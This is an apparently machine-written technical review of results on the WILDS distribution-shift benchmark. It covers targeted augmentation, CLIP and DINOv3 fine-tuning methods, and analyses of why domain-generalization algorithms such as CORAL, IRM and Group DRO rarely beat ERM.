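Researchers still use WILDS. LADDER's developers tested on FMoW and iWildCam in July 2026, and Vadlamani and colleagues used Camelyon17 and PovertyMap in September. When Ecosyste.ms checked the code repository in April 2025, it had last been updated on 26 January 2024 and had 14 open issues, although the official WILDS website describes the benchmark as under active development.

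*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) describes versions of two WILDS datasets that differ from the official ones. It lists an iWildCam training set of about 201,399 images from 323 locations, and an FMoW training set of more than 340,000 images from 45 countries, taken between 2014 and 2017. The official training sets are much smaller, and the official FMoW training images all date from before 2013. If the experiments used the splits as described, their scores are not comparable with those on the leaderboard.

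## Targeted augmentation and large pretrained models

The later algorithms gained at most a few points over well-tuned ERM. Two other changes raised the scores much more, and both work with ordinary ERM training. The first alters a feature of the training images that is known to differ between domains, such as stain colour in tissue slides. The second starts from a larger model pretrained on far more data. On Camelyon17, either change raises accuracy at the test hospital from about 70% to above 90%. On iWildCam, larger pretrained models have raised macro F1 at new cameras from 31 to above 50.

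### Randomizing only the misleading features

Generic data augmentations, such as flips and crops, alter the training images in the same way for every dataset. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, argue that the best alteration depends on what differs between domains. They sort the contents of an image into four kinds, shown here for a camera-trap photo:

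| | Helps to name the species at a new camera | Doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Similar at every camera | the animal's appearance | which way the animal faces |
| Differs between cameras | the habitat, such as forest or savanna | the exact trees and rocks in view |

A *targeted augmentation* randomizes only the features that vary between domains and are unrelated to the label. For iWildCam, Gao and colleagues cut each animal out of its photo and pasted it onto a background from another training camera that had photographed the same species. This avoids putting an elephant in a Guatemalan forest, for example. For Camelyon17, they randomly varied the colours of each patch along those of the two dyes that laboratories use, which leaves the shapes of the cells unchanged.

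These are the results on iWildCam, in macro F1:

| Training images | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 46.5 | 30.2 | 16.3 |
| Animals pasted onto any training background | 47.1 | 34.7 | 12.4 |
| Animals pasted onto backgrounds from cameras with the same species | 50.2 | 36.5 | 13.7 |

The targeted version gained 6.3 points at new cameras and 3.7 at familiar ones, so most of the gain was general improvement, and the gap between the two narrowed by only 2.6 points. Pasting animals onto any background gave the smallest gap but lower scores at both kinds of camera, because it breaks the useful link between species and habitat.

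On Camelyon17, the stain augmentation reached 90.5% at the test hospital, compared with 75.3% for the best of the generic augmentations and domain-invariance methods in the same experiments. Its accuracy at the training hospitals was similar to other methods', so here the gap between training and test hospitals closed. The 15.2-point lead is probably an overestimate, because LISA scored 77.1% in its own paper and ERM with generic augmentation reached 82.0% in another experiment, described below.

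### Why flips and crops help less

Gao and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about linear models. Each domain has $p$ hidden attributes, some of which affect the label while the others are misleading. With fewer than $p$ training domains, the data aren't enough to tell which attributes matter. When the domains are cameras, more photos per camera don't help, because every photo from a camera has the same attributes.

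Let $D$ be the number of training domains, and let $C$ be the extra error, compared with the best possible model, of a model that ignores everything that differs between domains. With unlimited data per domain, the expected extra error on new domains is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{no augmentation, or a generic one:} \quad & \text{at least } C\left(1-\frac{D}{p}\right) \text{ when } D<p\\
\text{randomizing everything that differs between domains:} \quad & \text{exactly } C
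\end{aligned}
$$

With targeted augmentation, the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to $(\log D)/D$ once the number of domains $D$ is large enough. Gao and colleagues ran simulations with 5 useful and 500 misleading attributes, and ten times as much variance between domains as within them. With those values and 243 domains, as in iWildCam, their formulas give an extra error of at least $0.52C$ without targeted augmentation and at most about $0.035C$ with it.

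The guarantee for targeted augmentation needs far more than three training domains, so it doesn't cover Camelyon17, which has only three and showed the largest measured gain. The theorem also assumes that the augmentation randomizes exactly the misleading attributes, which nobody can check on real photos. It is therefore best read as an explanation of why targeted augmentation can help.

In the simulations, generic augmentation lowered the error with 5,000 training examples in total, by making individual examples harder to memorize, but not with 100,000. The experiments on real images loosely fit this pattern. RandAugment, which applies random combinations of standard image changes, did well on both iWildCam and Camelyon17, though less well than the targeted versions. Mixup and CutMix, which splices parts of two images together, did worse than no augmentation on some datasets, possibly because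 they also distort the animal or the cells.

### Adding unlabelled data

The 14.5 million unlabelled examples in the 2021 extension of WILDS, some of them from the test domains themselves, made it possible to test whether such data could close the gaps. Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM with methods that use such data and tuned each one separately, in more than 600 experiments. The only clear successes were on Camelyon17 and FMoW:

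| Method | Camelyon17 ID | Camelyon17 OOD | FMoW ID | FMoW OOD | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no augmentation | 85.8 | 70.8 | 59.3 | 33.7 | 46.7 | 30.6 |
| ERM, generic augmentation | 90.6 | 82.0 | 60.6 | 34.8 | 47.0 | 32.2 |
| Noisy Student | 93.2 | 86.7 | 61.3 | 37.8 | 47.5 | 32.1 |
| SwAV | 92.3 | 91.4 | 61.8 | 36.3 | 47.3 | 29.0 |
| ERM with true labels for the added images | – | – | 65.4 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 44.0 |

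The FMoW scores are for the worst region. Noisy Student uses a trained model to label the new images, then trains a second model on heavily augmented versions of them. SwAV pretrains a network to assign differently augmented copies of the same image to the same cluster. Both methods depend on augmentation, which is much less developed for text and molecules. No method clearly beat ERM on the text, molecule, wheat or poverty datasets.

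Augmentation alone raised ERM's score on Camelyon17 by 11.2 points, which is more than half of the total gain and about 3.4 standard errors if each average covers ten seeds. The augmentation was generic, but it included random colour changes that happened to imitate the difference in staining. On FMoW, both scores rose a little with SwAV, and the gap between them stayed at about 25 points.

The last row of the table shows the results when the added images are labeled. On iWildCam, these images came from 3,215 additional cameras. Training on them with their true labels raised the score at new cameras by 11.8 points and at familiar ones by 7.6, narrowing the gap from 14.8 to 10.6. Adding many more cameras therefore helps, as Beery and colleagues had expected, but most of the gap remains even with about 14 times as many.

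### D-GAP: augmentation without expert knowledge

Someone has to design a targeted augmentation for each dataset. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *D-GAP*, tried to automate this. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The phases carry most of the shapes, while the amplitudes carry more of the overall appearance, such as contrast and colour. D-GAP works as follows:

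1. Take a labelled training image and an image from the target domain.
2. For each wave pattern, measure how strongly the model's loss reacts to a change in its amplitude.
3. Mix the two images' amplitudes, $A_{\text{mix}} = (1-m)A_1 + m A_2$, with a larger share $m$ where the loss reacts more strongly. Keep the phases of the training image.
4. Blend the result with a simple pixel-by-pixel mix of the two images, which restores some fine detail.

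| Training images | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD | Camelyon17 ID | Camelyon17 OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 46.4 | 31.2 | 92.3 | 91.4 |
| D-GAP, fixed choice of low frequencies | 51.2 | 36.0 | 98.3 | 96.1 |
| D-GAP | 51.9 | 36.8 | 98.6 | 96.4 |

On iWildCam, D-GAP raised both scores by about 5.5 points, so the gap did not change. The result matches Gao and colleagues' 36.5 without using cut-out animals. On Camelyon17, most of the gain over 70% came from SwAV pretraining on the unlabelled slides, before D-GAP was applied. D-GAP's new step, which chooses the mix based on how the model responds, added only 0.8 and 0.3 points over a fixed choice of frequencies, and each training step took nearly four times as long as in ERM.

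### Does the shift have to be known in advance?

Targeted augmentation solves an easier problem than a general-purpose algorithm faces on WILDS, because its designer has to know that stain colour or background is the cause of the difficulty. Using that knowledge is legitimate in these two cases, since pathologists know that laboratories stain differently, and ecologists know that backgrounds vary, without looking at the test set.

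The domain knowledge can also be rough. Pasting animals onto any background, regardless of habitat, still gained 4.5 points at new cameras, compared with 6.3 when the augmentation took habitat into account. D-GAP needs no such knowledge, but it does need images from the target domain, so its task is domain adaptation rather than domain generalization.

The objection is much stronger for the other datasets. Nobody has established what changed in the African images in FMoW after 2013, so there is no obvious feature to randomize. On PovertyMap, generic augmentation barely changed the correlation in new countries (0.49 with it, 0.50 without). There is also no accepted way to alter a product review so that only the reviewer's habits change.

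### Fine-tuning CLIP

A large pretrained model requires less knowledge of the shift. Most work on WILDS has used CLIP, which consists of an image network $f$ and a text network $g$. Its training loss for image $i$ in a minibatch, where each image comes with a caption, is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\,f(\text{image}_i)\cdot g(\text{text}_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\,f(\text{image}_i)\cdot g(\text{text}_j)}}$$

plus the same expression with images and texts swapped. The loss falls when an image's features are closer to its own caption than to the other captions. CLIP can classify images without further training, by picking the closest among captions such as "a photo of an ocelot". This is called zero-shot classification.

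Standard fine-tuning of CLIP discards the text network and trains a classifier with cross-entropy loss. In *Finetune like you pretrain*, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed FLYP, which turns each label into a caption and continues training with CLIP's original loss. If a minibatch contains two ocelot photos, the loss pushes each away from the other's identical caption. Surprisingly, correcting for this made the results worse.

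Two other methods average the parameters of several models. WiSE-FT averages the fine-tuned model with the original one:

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}$$

*Model soups* (2022) describes averaging the weights of many models fine-tuned with different settings. Its best version adds a model to the average only if accuracy on held-out data improves. The result is a single model, so it takes no more compute to run than one of the original models.

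Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, compared several of these methods and their own, SAE-FT, on the same mid-sized CLIP model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's features down into a larger set of simpler ones, of which only a few are active for any image. SAE-FT trains one on the original CLIP, then fine-tunes CLIP with a penalty for activating simple features that were inactive before. CLIP can still change how much weight it gives to a feature that was already active, such as "ladder".

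| Model | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD | Gap | FMoW ID (average) | FMoW OOD (worst region) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, Koh and colleagues | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | 59.7 | 32.3 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 8.7 | 11.0 | −2.3 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| CLIP, standard fine-tuning | 47.2 | 35.6 | 11.6 | 68.6 | 40.2 |
| FLYP | 48.5 | 36.6 | 11.9 | 68.6 | 40.1 |
| WiSE-FT, best $\alpha$ | 44.8 | 33.1 | 11.7 | 69.2 | 42.1 |
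| Penalty on any change in features | 48.1 | 34.7 | 13.4 | 69.2 | 42.8 |
| SAE-FT | 49.6 | 38.1 | 11.5 | 69.2 | 42.8 |

The switch to CLIP accounts for most of the improvement. On iWildCam, plain fine-tuning of CLIP matches the 2020 baseline at familiar cameras and beats it by 4.6 points at new ones, which closes over a quarter of the gap between familiar and new cameras. Refinements to fine-tuning mostly change both scores together. SAE-FT beats plain fine-tuning by 2.5 points at new cameras, with a spread of 1.6 over three runs.

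On FMoW, the ID and OOD scores both rose by about eight points, and the gap between them did not shrink. Miller and colleagues had seen the same pattern earlier, when a simple classifier on CLIP's features stayed on the line that relates ID to OOD accuracy for other models. They suggest this is because the web images CLIP was trained on include few satellite photos.

WiSE-FT scores below plain fine-tuning on iWildCam, although its best setting should do at least as well, because WiSE-FT with $\alpha = 1$ is plain fine-tuning. Morelli and colleagues took the plain fine-tuning and FLYP scores from another paper, so differences of two or three points between rows may come from the training setup. WiSE-FT also works best when the original model is already good. On ImageNet, where zero-shot CLIP scores 68.3%, WiSE-FT raised accuracy on four shifted test sets from 59.1% to 64.4%. On iWildCam, the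 zero-shot model is too inaccurate to help much.

Larger versions of CLIP raise both scores further. With the largest model they tried, Goyal and colleagues beat the top iWildCam leaderboard entry, a soup made from more than 70 fine-tuned models, by 2.3 points at familiar cameras and 2.7 at new ones. Gao and colleagues combined a large CLIP with their targeted augmentations and averaged five seeds:

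| Large CLIP model | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD | Camelyon17 ID | Camelyon17 OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 55.6 | 43.5 | 99.5 | 96.0 |
| With targeted augmentation | 56.6 | 45.5 | 99.4 | 97.1 |

The gains from targeted augmentation and large pretrained models overlap. Stain augmentation added many points for a small network, but only 1.1 when the starting model already reached 96.0% at the new hospital. On iWildCam, a gap of more than 11 points remains even when both are used.

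*AutoFT* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tunes the training objective by searching over the weights of nine loss terms, including FLYP's loss and the distance from the original parameters. It picks the combination that does best on up to 1,000 examples from the OOD validation set. It improved on the previous best OOD scores by 6.0 points on iWildCam and 1.5 on FMoW.

### Adapting a model with metadata

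In *Who Needs Labels?*, Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026) started from DINOv3, a model that Meta pretrained on images without captions. They compared fine-tuning the whole model with training only a small classifier on its frozen features. They also tested their own method, FINO, which adapts the model to the new kind of image by continuing its pretraining on the WILDS training images, without their labels, and then freezes it. FINO pulls together images that share useful metadata, and reverses the training signal for misleading metadata so that the model becomes worse at recognising it. On FMoW, it encourages features that reveal the subregion and suppresses those that reveal the year.

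| DINOv3, trained by | iWildCam, new cameras | FMoW, worst region |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 43.4 | 40.5 |
| CORAL | 38.5 | 45.9 |
| Group DRO | 26.1 | 46.4 |
| Freezing it | 51.4 | 45.0 |
| Continued pretraining, no metadata | 50.0 | 48.4 |
| FINO | 52.9 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.8) |

The same comparison lists AutoFT at 52.0 on iWildCam and 51.8 on FMoW. Fine-tuning lowered the model's score at new cameras by eight points, which suggests that it overwrote features that would have transferred. CORAL and Group DRO beat plain fine-tuning on FMoW, unlike in the original WILDS results, but they barely beat the frozen model, and both did much worse on iWildCam.

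This comparison has only OOD scores, but a further experiment on FMoW has both ID and OOD scores. FINO's worst-region score was 72.1 on ID data and 53.3 on later images. A version guided by land-use labels instead of metadata scored 72.3 and 48.3, so FINO's gap was about five points smaller with nearly the same ID score. FINO's gap was 18.8 points, compared with 26.0 for the 2020 baseline on the same two measures, and part of both gaps reflects harder test images.

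FINO's gain depended on the choice of metadata fields, which Gardès and colleagues based on prior knowledge and validation scores. When they encouraged all 13 available fields on FMoW, the score was 48.4, the same as with no metadata. As with the pasted backgrounds, the method has to keep the helpful differences between domains and discard only the rest.

### Models pretrained on tissue slides

Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, used Phikon, a pathology model pretrained on about 40 million tissue images. They froze the model and trained several classifiers on its features for Camelyon17. Two were Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between a new example and the training examples. The ranking score in the table is the chance that the classifier rates a random tumour patch as more suspicious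 than a random normal one.

| Classifier on Phikon's features | Accuracy, test hospital | Tumour patches missed | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network (one run) | 81.1 | 37.7% | 95.6 |
| Gaussian process, usual approximation | 84.8 (2.2) | 30.4% | 99.4 |
| Gaussian process, slower sampling method | 97.3 (0.0) | 3.1% | 99.2 |

Pathology pretraining therefore doesn't guarantee a good score at a new hospital. The two Gaussian processes rank the patches almost equally well, but one misses ten times as many tumours. That model's features separate tumour from normal tissue, but the cut-off it learned at the training hospitals is wrong for the new one. Teney and colleagues had found something similar in a much smaller network.

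Zheng and colleagues don't report accuracy on the training hospitals, so their results don't show how much of a gap remains. Both scores are available for CLIP, and its gap is 3.5 points.

### Could the pretraining data contain the test images?

A model pretrained on web images may already have trained on photos from iWildCam's test cameras, or even on the test photos themselves. The WILDS developers guarded against a similar overlap when they chose the training repositories for Py150. iWildCam's photos are in a public online library, and OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data, so outsiders cannot check whether it includes them. Goyal and colleagues also tested a CLIP model trained on LAION, a public collection that can be searched.

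CLIP's zero-shot scores are some evidence against simple memorization, since a model that had learned the test photos together with their species names would score higher than 11.0 on them. But training on those photos without useful captions could still have helped CLIP handle the backgrounds at the test cameras. That would shrink the gap without changing the ID score, as the switch to CLIP did on iWildCam. Training on a wider range of forest and savanna photos would have the same effect.

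For DINOv3, the concern is less that its pretraining data contains copies of the benchmark's images than that the two are similar. Gardès and colleagues note that iWildCam's photos are unusually close to that data. When they repeated the experiment with SigLIP2, a model of the same type pretrained on images with text, the frozen model scored 11.3 at new cameras instead of 51.4, and FINO raised it only to 21.4. The frozen models' scores were closer on FMoW, at 30.0 and 45.0. The iWildCam score depends far more on the choice of pretrained model than on the adaptation method, though the two models differ in their training objectives as well as their data.

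How much this matters depends on how the score is used. An ecologist installing a new camera benefits from a model trained on many similar places. Training on copies of the test photos doesn't help with that camera, because photos from a future camera cannot be in any existing model's training data. The cleanest check would be to test on cameras installed after the model's release, as Rahman and colleagues did with recent code repositories.

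## Why the specialised algorithms left the gaps open

CORAL, IRM and Group DRO almost never beat ERM on WILDS, and later algorithms gained little over a well-tuned ERM. Researchers have proposed several explanations. More than one can hold for the same dataset, and most can be tested against the published scores.

### Matching features when cameras see different animals

CORAL penalizes features whose averages differ between domains, but a useful feature should have different averages if the domains contain different proportions of each class. Suppose 80% of camera A's photos show turkeys and 20% show ocelots, while camera B's proportions are the reverse. A feature that is 1 for every turkey and 0 for every ocelot separates the two classes perfectly, but CORAL penalizes it because it averages 0.8 on camera A and 0.2 on camera B.

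| | Camera A | Camera B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the feature | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Variance of the feature | 0.16 | 0.16 |

CORAL's penalty is $(0.8-0.2)^2 + (0.16-0.16)^2 = 0.36$, although the feature names every animal correctly.

Removing the penalty by making the features identically distributed at both cameras would be costly. The model would then label the same share $s$ of photos as turkeys at each camera. At least $|0.8-s|$ of its answers would be wrong at camera A and at least $|s-0.2|$ at camera B, so the two error rates satisfy

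$$\varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_B \;\ge\; |0.8-s| + |s-0.2| \;\ge\; 0.6$$

The average error would be at least 30% on a task that the original feature solves perfectly. *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2022) cites earlier work by Zhao and colleagues for the general result that matching features cannot ensure good performance in a new domain.

A network can partly avoid the penalty. If it multiplies the feature by 0.1, the penalty from the means falls to 0.0036, and the final classifier can compensate for the smaller feature with larger weights. A weak penalty may therefore have little effect, good or bad.

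CORAL's scores don't support the explanation that unequal class proportions left the gaps open. That explanation should fit iWildCam best, because Koh and colleagues note that every camera has its own mix of species. Yet iWildCam is the only domain generalization dataset on which CORAL beat ERM, by 1.8 points. CORAL scored 10.8 points below ERM on Camelyon17, and unequal class proportions can't have caused that loss because the developers balanced every hospital to half tumour and half normal patches.

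Matching feature distributions can also fail when the class proportions are equal. Tumour patches from a new hospital might get the features that normal patches have at the training hospitals, and vice versa. The overall distributions would match perfectly, and the classifier would be wrong every time.

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, measured what matching does to the features. To test how well the domains match, they trained a simple classifier to name the domain from the features. To test how useful the features are in the unseen domains, they trained another to predict the label there. On Camelyon17, stronger matching made the features less useful at unseen hospitals. On Colored MNIST, most algorithms matched the training domains to one another but not to the unseen ones. These results suggest that matching itself did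 damage on Camelyon17, for a reason other than class proportions.

### Penalties estimated from eight examples

By default, CORAL and IRM had eight examples from each domain in a minibatch. Suppose a feature has variance $\sigma^2$ in two domains, with true means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the means of $n$ independent examples from each, the penalty on the means is on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(m_1-m_2)^2\big] = (\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}$$

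With $n=8$, the last term is $0.25\sigma^2$, so two identical domains would appear to have means half a standard deviation apart.

Averaging over many training steps doesn't remove this term. Because it is proportional to the variance within each domain, training can lower it by making the features vary less, but some of that variation separates the classes. If both cameras photographed turkeys and ocelots equally often, the perfect feature would have a variance of 0.25, and CORAL's penalty on it would still average 0.06, or 0.008 with 64 photos per camera.

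The best evidence for this explanation comes from OGB-MolPCBA, where a typical scaffold has only eight molecules and the penalized models couldn't even fit the training data. On iWildCam, Koh and colleagues suspect a different estimation error, which makes IRM's penalty too low for cameras with few photos. The search over penalty weights also mostly selected the smallest available, as one would expect if noisy penalties were harmful.

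But the search would have chosen the same weights if the penalties were unhelpful. Rosenfeld and colleagues separated the two possibilities by training only the final classifier, on fixed features, and computing the loss on all the training data at once, which eliminates minibatch noise. IRM's accuracy still appeared to fall as its penalty grew. They concluded that IRM's gains over ERM in this setting came mainly from weighting every domain equally, which is also how Koh and colleagues explain IRM's gain on CivilComments.

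Noise in the penalty estimate is a plausible cause where domains are tiny, but an exact penalty might not help either. The WILDS baselines can't show whether noise is a cause on the other datasets, because Koh and colleagues used the same total batch size for every method.

### Reweighting a model that has no errors left

Group DRO works only while the training loss stays above zero. Koh and colleagues cite Byrd and Lipton (2019) for the same point about reweighting in general.

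Group DRO's weights change much more slowly when losses are near zero. With the WILDS step size of 0.01 and losses of 2.0 and 0.5, the weights of two domains move from 50:50 to 60:40 in about 27 updates. With losses of 0.002 and 0.001, the same change takes about 40,500 updates.

In a simple linear classifier, the weights given to training examples eventually stop mattering. Suppose two normal patches have darkness values of 0.1 and 0.3, and two tumour patches have values of 0.7 and 0.9. Any cut-off between 0.3 and 0.7 classifies all four correctly. Continued training with cross-entropy moves the cut-off towards 0.5, halfway between the darkest normal patch and the lightest tumour patch, no matter which patches have more weight.

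The CelebA results described earlier show that this can happen in practice, but it is a weak explanation for the WILDS results because Koh and colleagues stopped training early to avoid the problem. If the weights had lost their effect, Group DRO would also have scored about the same as ERM. It did on Camelyon17, where the 1.9-point difference is within the noise. On iWildCam, RxRx1 and OGB-MolPCBA it scored 4.8 to 7.1 points below ERM, so the changed weighting clearly had a harmful effect.

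### Good features, wrong classifier

ERM may already learn features that work in new domains and fail only in how its final layer combines them. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with ERM on the training domains.
2. They froze its features and trained a new linear classifier on labelled examples from all domains, including the test domain.
3. For comparison, they trained the whole network on all domains, again including the test domain.

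The new classifier was scored on examples not used for training. It beat the best existing methods by roughly 10 to 15 points and usually came close to the network trained on everything, though it was about five points behind on a few domains. A classifier trained the same way on the network's features from before fine-tuning did not reliably do well, so the useful features came from ERM training on the training domains.

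The experiment used four DomainBed datasets (Office-Home, PACS, VLCS and DomainNet) and none from WILDS. It shows only that a good classifier exists, because finding that classifier required labels from the test domain.

Rosenfeld and colleagues developed DARE to look for a classifier that works on a new domain without using labels from that domain. It rescales a trained network's frozen features so that they have the same covariance in every training domain, and requires the classifier to favour no class at a domain's average feature. For a new domain, it uses the average of the training domains' rescalings. Unlike DARE, CORAL aligns domains by changing the network, which can destroy useful features.

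The table shows accuracy averaged over the test domains of each dataset, with every method using the same frozen features:

| Method for the final classifier | Office-Home | PACS | VLCS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.0 | 83.9 | 77.9 | 40.1 |
| ERM, domains weighted equally | 67.0 | 84.0 | 78.1 | 41.9 |
| IRM | 67.0 | 84.1 | 77.6 | 42.0 |
| Group DRO | 67.3 | 84.1 | 78.1 | 40.2 |
| DARE | 69.2 | 84.9 | 77.7 | 42.4 |

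IRM and Group DRO no longer perform worse than ERM, except for IRM on VLCS. Much of their harm in full training may therefore come from learning worse features or from being hard to optimize in a deep network. But DARE's largest gain is 3.2 points, far less than the gain from test-domain labels, so the classifier is still hard to fix even though it is known to be the problem.

Several WILDS datasets offer similar evidence. On Camelyon17, Teney and colleagues found classifiers on a frozen network that did far better at the test hospital than the ordinary one. Galstyan and colleagues offer a way to measure how much of the error is due to the classifier, by comparing three error rates on the test domains:

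| Classifier on the same features | Error on the test domains (invented) |
|---|---|
| best one for the test domains alone | 5% |
| best one for training and test domains together | 9% |
| the one the algorithm actually learned | 30% |

In this invented case, the features account for 5 points of the error, inconsistency between training and test domains for 4, and the choice of classifier for 21. Galstyan and colleagues found that the largest source of error varied with the method, the dataset, the strength of the penalty and the length of training, so no single diagnosis will cover every algorithm on every dataset.

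On FMoW, retraining the last layer on more recent images raised worst-region accuracy by about ten points. Izmailov and colleagues reached 50% after further improvements, slightly above the 48.6% in the mixed-to-test comparison, though the models differ. Retraining the last layer also matched Group DRO on CivilComments.

Kirichenko and colleagues got a comparable result on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Models trained on these images relied on the background, but when tested on birds against plain grey, they did almost as well as models trained without backgrounds. The same may be true of animals and backgrounds in iWildCam, although the drop at new cameras after Gardès and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv3 suggests that the features are the problem.

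### The same input with a different answer

If the relation between inputs and labels changes, the rule that fits the training domains is wrong for the new one. Invariance methods look for features whose relation to the label is stable, so they cannot work if no such features exist.

Cai and colleagues tested for this on FMoW with the decomposition described earlier. They compared ERM with DANN (domain-adversarial neural network), which trains features to predict the label while making it hard to tell training images from test images. DANN sees the test images without their labels. For each model, Cai and colleagues split the loss in average accuracy into three parts, in percentage points with standard errors in brackets:

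| Source of the loss | ERM | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| more of the hard but familiar inputs | 2.82 (0.15) | 0.25 (0.13) |
| same features, different answers | −0.04 (0.40) | 5.29 (0.40) |
| rare or unseen inputs | 4.62 (0.15) | 1.49 (0.13) |
| Total | 7.40 | 7.03 |

ERM did worse on the later images because most of them had features that were rare in the training data or hard to classify. None of its loss came from changes in the correct labels for images with the same features. DANN is designed to make the two periods look alike, and this removed most of the loss from rare or hard features. But it also meant that images with the same features had different correct labels before and after the shift, so the total loss barely changed.

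This is strong evidence against changed answers as the cause of ERM's average loss on FMoW, and further evidence that matching features can do harm. It is weaker evidence about the worst region, Africa, because the method works on average losses and cannot directly handle worst-group accuracy or macro F1, and Africa makes up only 12% of the test images. DANN also isn't one of the three WILDS baselines, although CORAL, which is, has a similar aim.

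Changed answers are more plausible on Amazon, as Zhu and colleagues argue, but the small gain from adding a reviewer's other reviews doesn't settle whether they occur.

On PovertyMap, signs of wealth may also differ between countries, yet a model trained on some images from every country did as well in the test countries as elsewhere. Either the signs of wealth differ little between countries, or the images contain enough information about their location for one model to interpret them correctly. In the second case, an algorithm that removes information about the country makes the images harder to interpret. The published results are consistent with this, since adding coordinates helped a great deal, while CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, which treated countries as domains, did not help.

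### Accuracy on familiar data carries over

Miller and colleagues found that OOD accuracy follows ID accuracy closely for many kinds of model, even though the two are far apart. The straight-line fits described earlier came from more than 3,000 models trained on several datasets, and two WILDS datasets showed a clear trend:

| Dataset | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
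| iWildCam, trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On FMoW, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. The iWildCam trend was less regular when the familiar photos were divided differently into training and test sets. Camelyon17 showed no clear trend, and Miller and colleagues tested no other WILDS datasets.

They offer a simple mathematical model of how such a line can arise. There are two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and inputs scatter around $\mu y$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$, moves it by $\beta$ in a random direction and multiplies $\sigma$ by $\gamma$. For a linear classifier trained without knowledge of that direction, and inputs with many dimensions,

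$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID accuracy})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\alpha=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$, an ID accuracy of 95% gives an OOD accuracy of 87.5%, and 85% gives 76.6%. An algorithm that costs ten points on familiar data would then cost eleven on shifted data.

The WILDS baselines suggest that the pattern extends to datasets Miller and colleagues did not test. For each dataset below, take a straight line through ERM's scores and those of the weakest method (IRM on RxRx1 and iWildCam, equal class weights on Amazon), and use it to predict the other methods' OOD scores from their ID scores:

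| Dataset and metric | Method | ID | OOD predicted by the line | OOD measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RxRx1, accuracy | CORAL | 34.0 | 28.3 | 28.4 |
| | Group DRO | 28.1 | 23.4 | 23.0 |
| Amazon, average accuracy | CORAL | 73.4 | 70.8 | 71.1 |
| | IRM | 72.9 | 70.4 | 70.5 |
| | Group DRO | 72.5 | 70.1 | 70.0 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | CORAL | 43.5 | 28.7 | 32.8 |
| | Group DRO | 37.5 | 24.9 | 23.9 |
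| | Equal label weights | 42.2 | 27.9 | 26.2 |

On RxRx1 and Amazon, the predictions are within half a point of the actual scores, and the Py150 scores also fall on a line. The only clear exception is CORAL on iWildCam, which scores four points above the line. That gap is about 2.5 standard errors, slightly too small to be reliable with three seeds.

The line explains why the algorithms' accuracy losses on familiar data also appear in new domains. It doesn't explain their cause, which could be noisy penalties, equal sampling of very unequal domains or poor tuning.

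Miller and colleagues show that a deliberately bad model can lie above the line. Replacing half of the two-class model's answers with coin flips lowers its accuracy from 95% to 72.5% on ID data and from 87.5% to 68.8% on shifted data. The line predicts 66.2% on shifted data for a model with 72.5% ID accuracy, so the worse model appears more robust.

The line is not a fixed limit either. On iWildCam, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch, possibly because ImageNet photos show animals and scenes from more angles. The mathematical model allows for this because data from elsewhere can contain information about the direction of the shift. On CivilComments, balanced training raises worst-group accuracy but lowers average accuracy, so the usual relation doesn't hold there.

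### Which explanation fits which dataset

The table gives the best-supported explanation for the algorithms' results on each dataset, and a question that the published experiments leave open.

| Dataset | Best-supported explanation | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | lower scores at familiar cameras carried over for IRM and Group DRO | Did the error in IRM's penalty cause its collapse? |
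| Camelyon17 | matching made features less useful at unseen hospitals; ERM's final classifier was also poor | Can a few labelled slides identify a good classifier? |
| RxRx1 | lower scores on familiar experiments carried over | Why did IRM fit even those so badly? |
| OGB-MolPCBA | penalties estimated from too few molecules | How much harm did equal sampling of scaffolds do? |
| GlobalWheat | none, as only Group DRO ran | Would feature matching help a detection model? |
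| CivilComments | the final classifier, which balanced data largely repairs | How much of the remaining gap is label noise? |
| FMoW | the final classifier, trained without recent images | Did the answers change within Africa? |
| PovertyMap | hiding the country may remove useful information | Do signs of wealth differ between countries? |
| Amazon | lower average accuracy carried over; reviewers also rate differently | Would a few past ratings close the gap? |
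| Py150 | lower scores on familiar repositories carried over | Did equal sampling of repositories cause the loss? |
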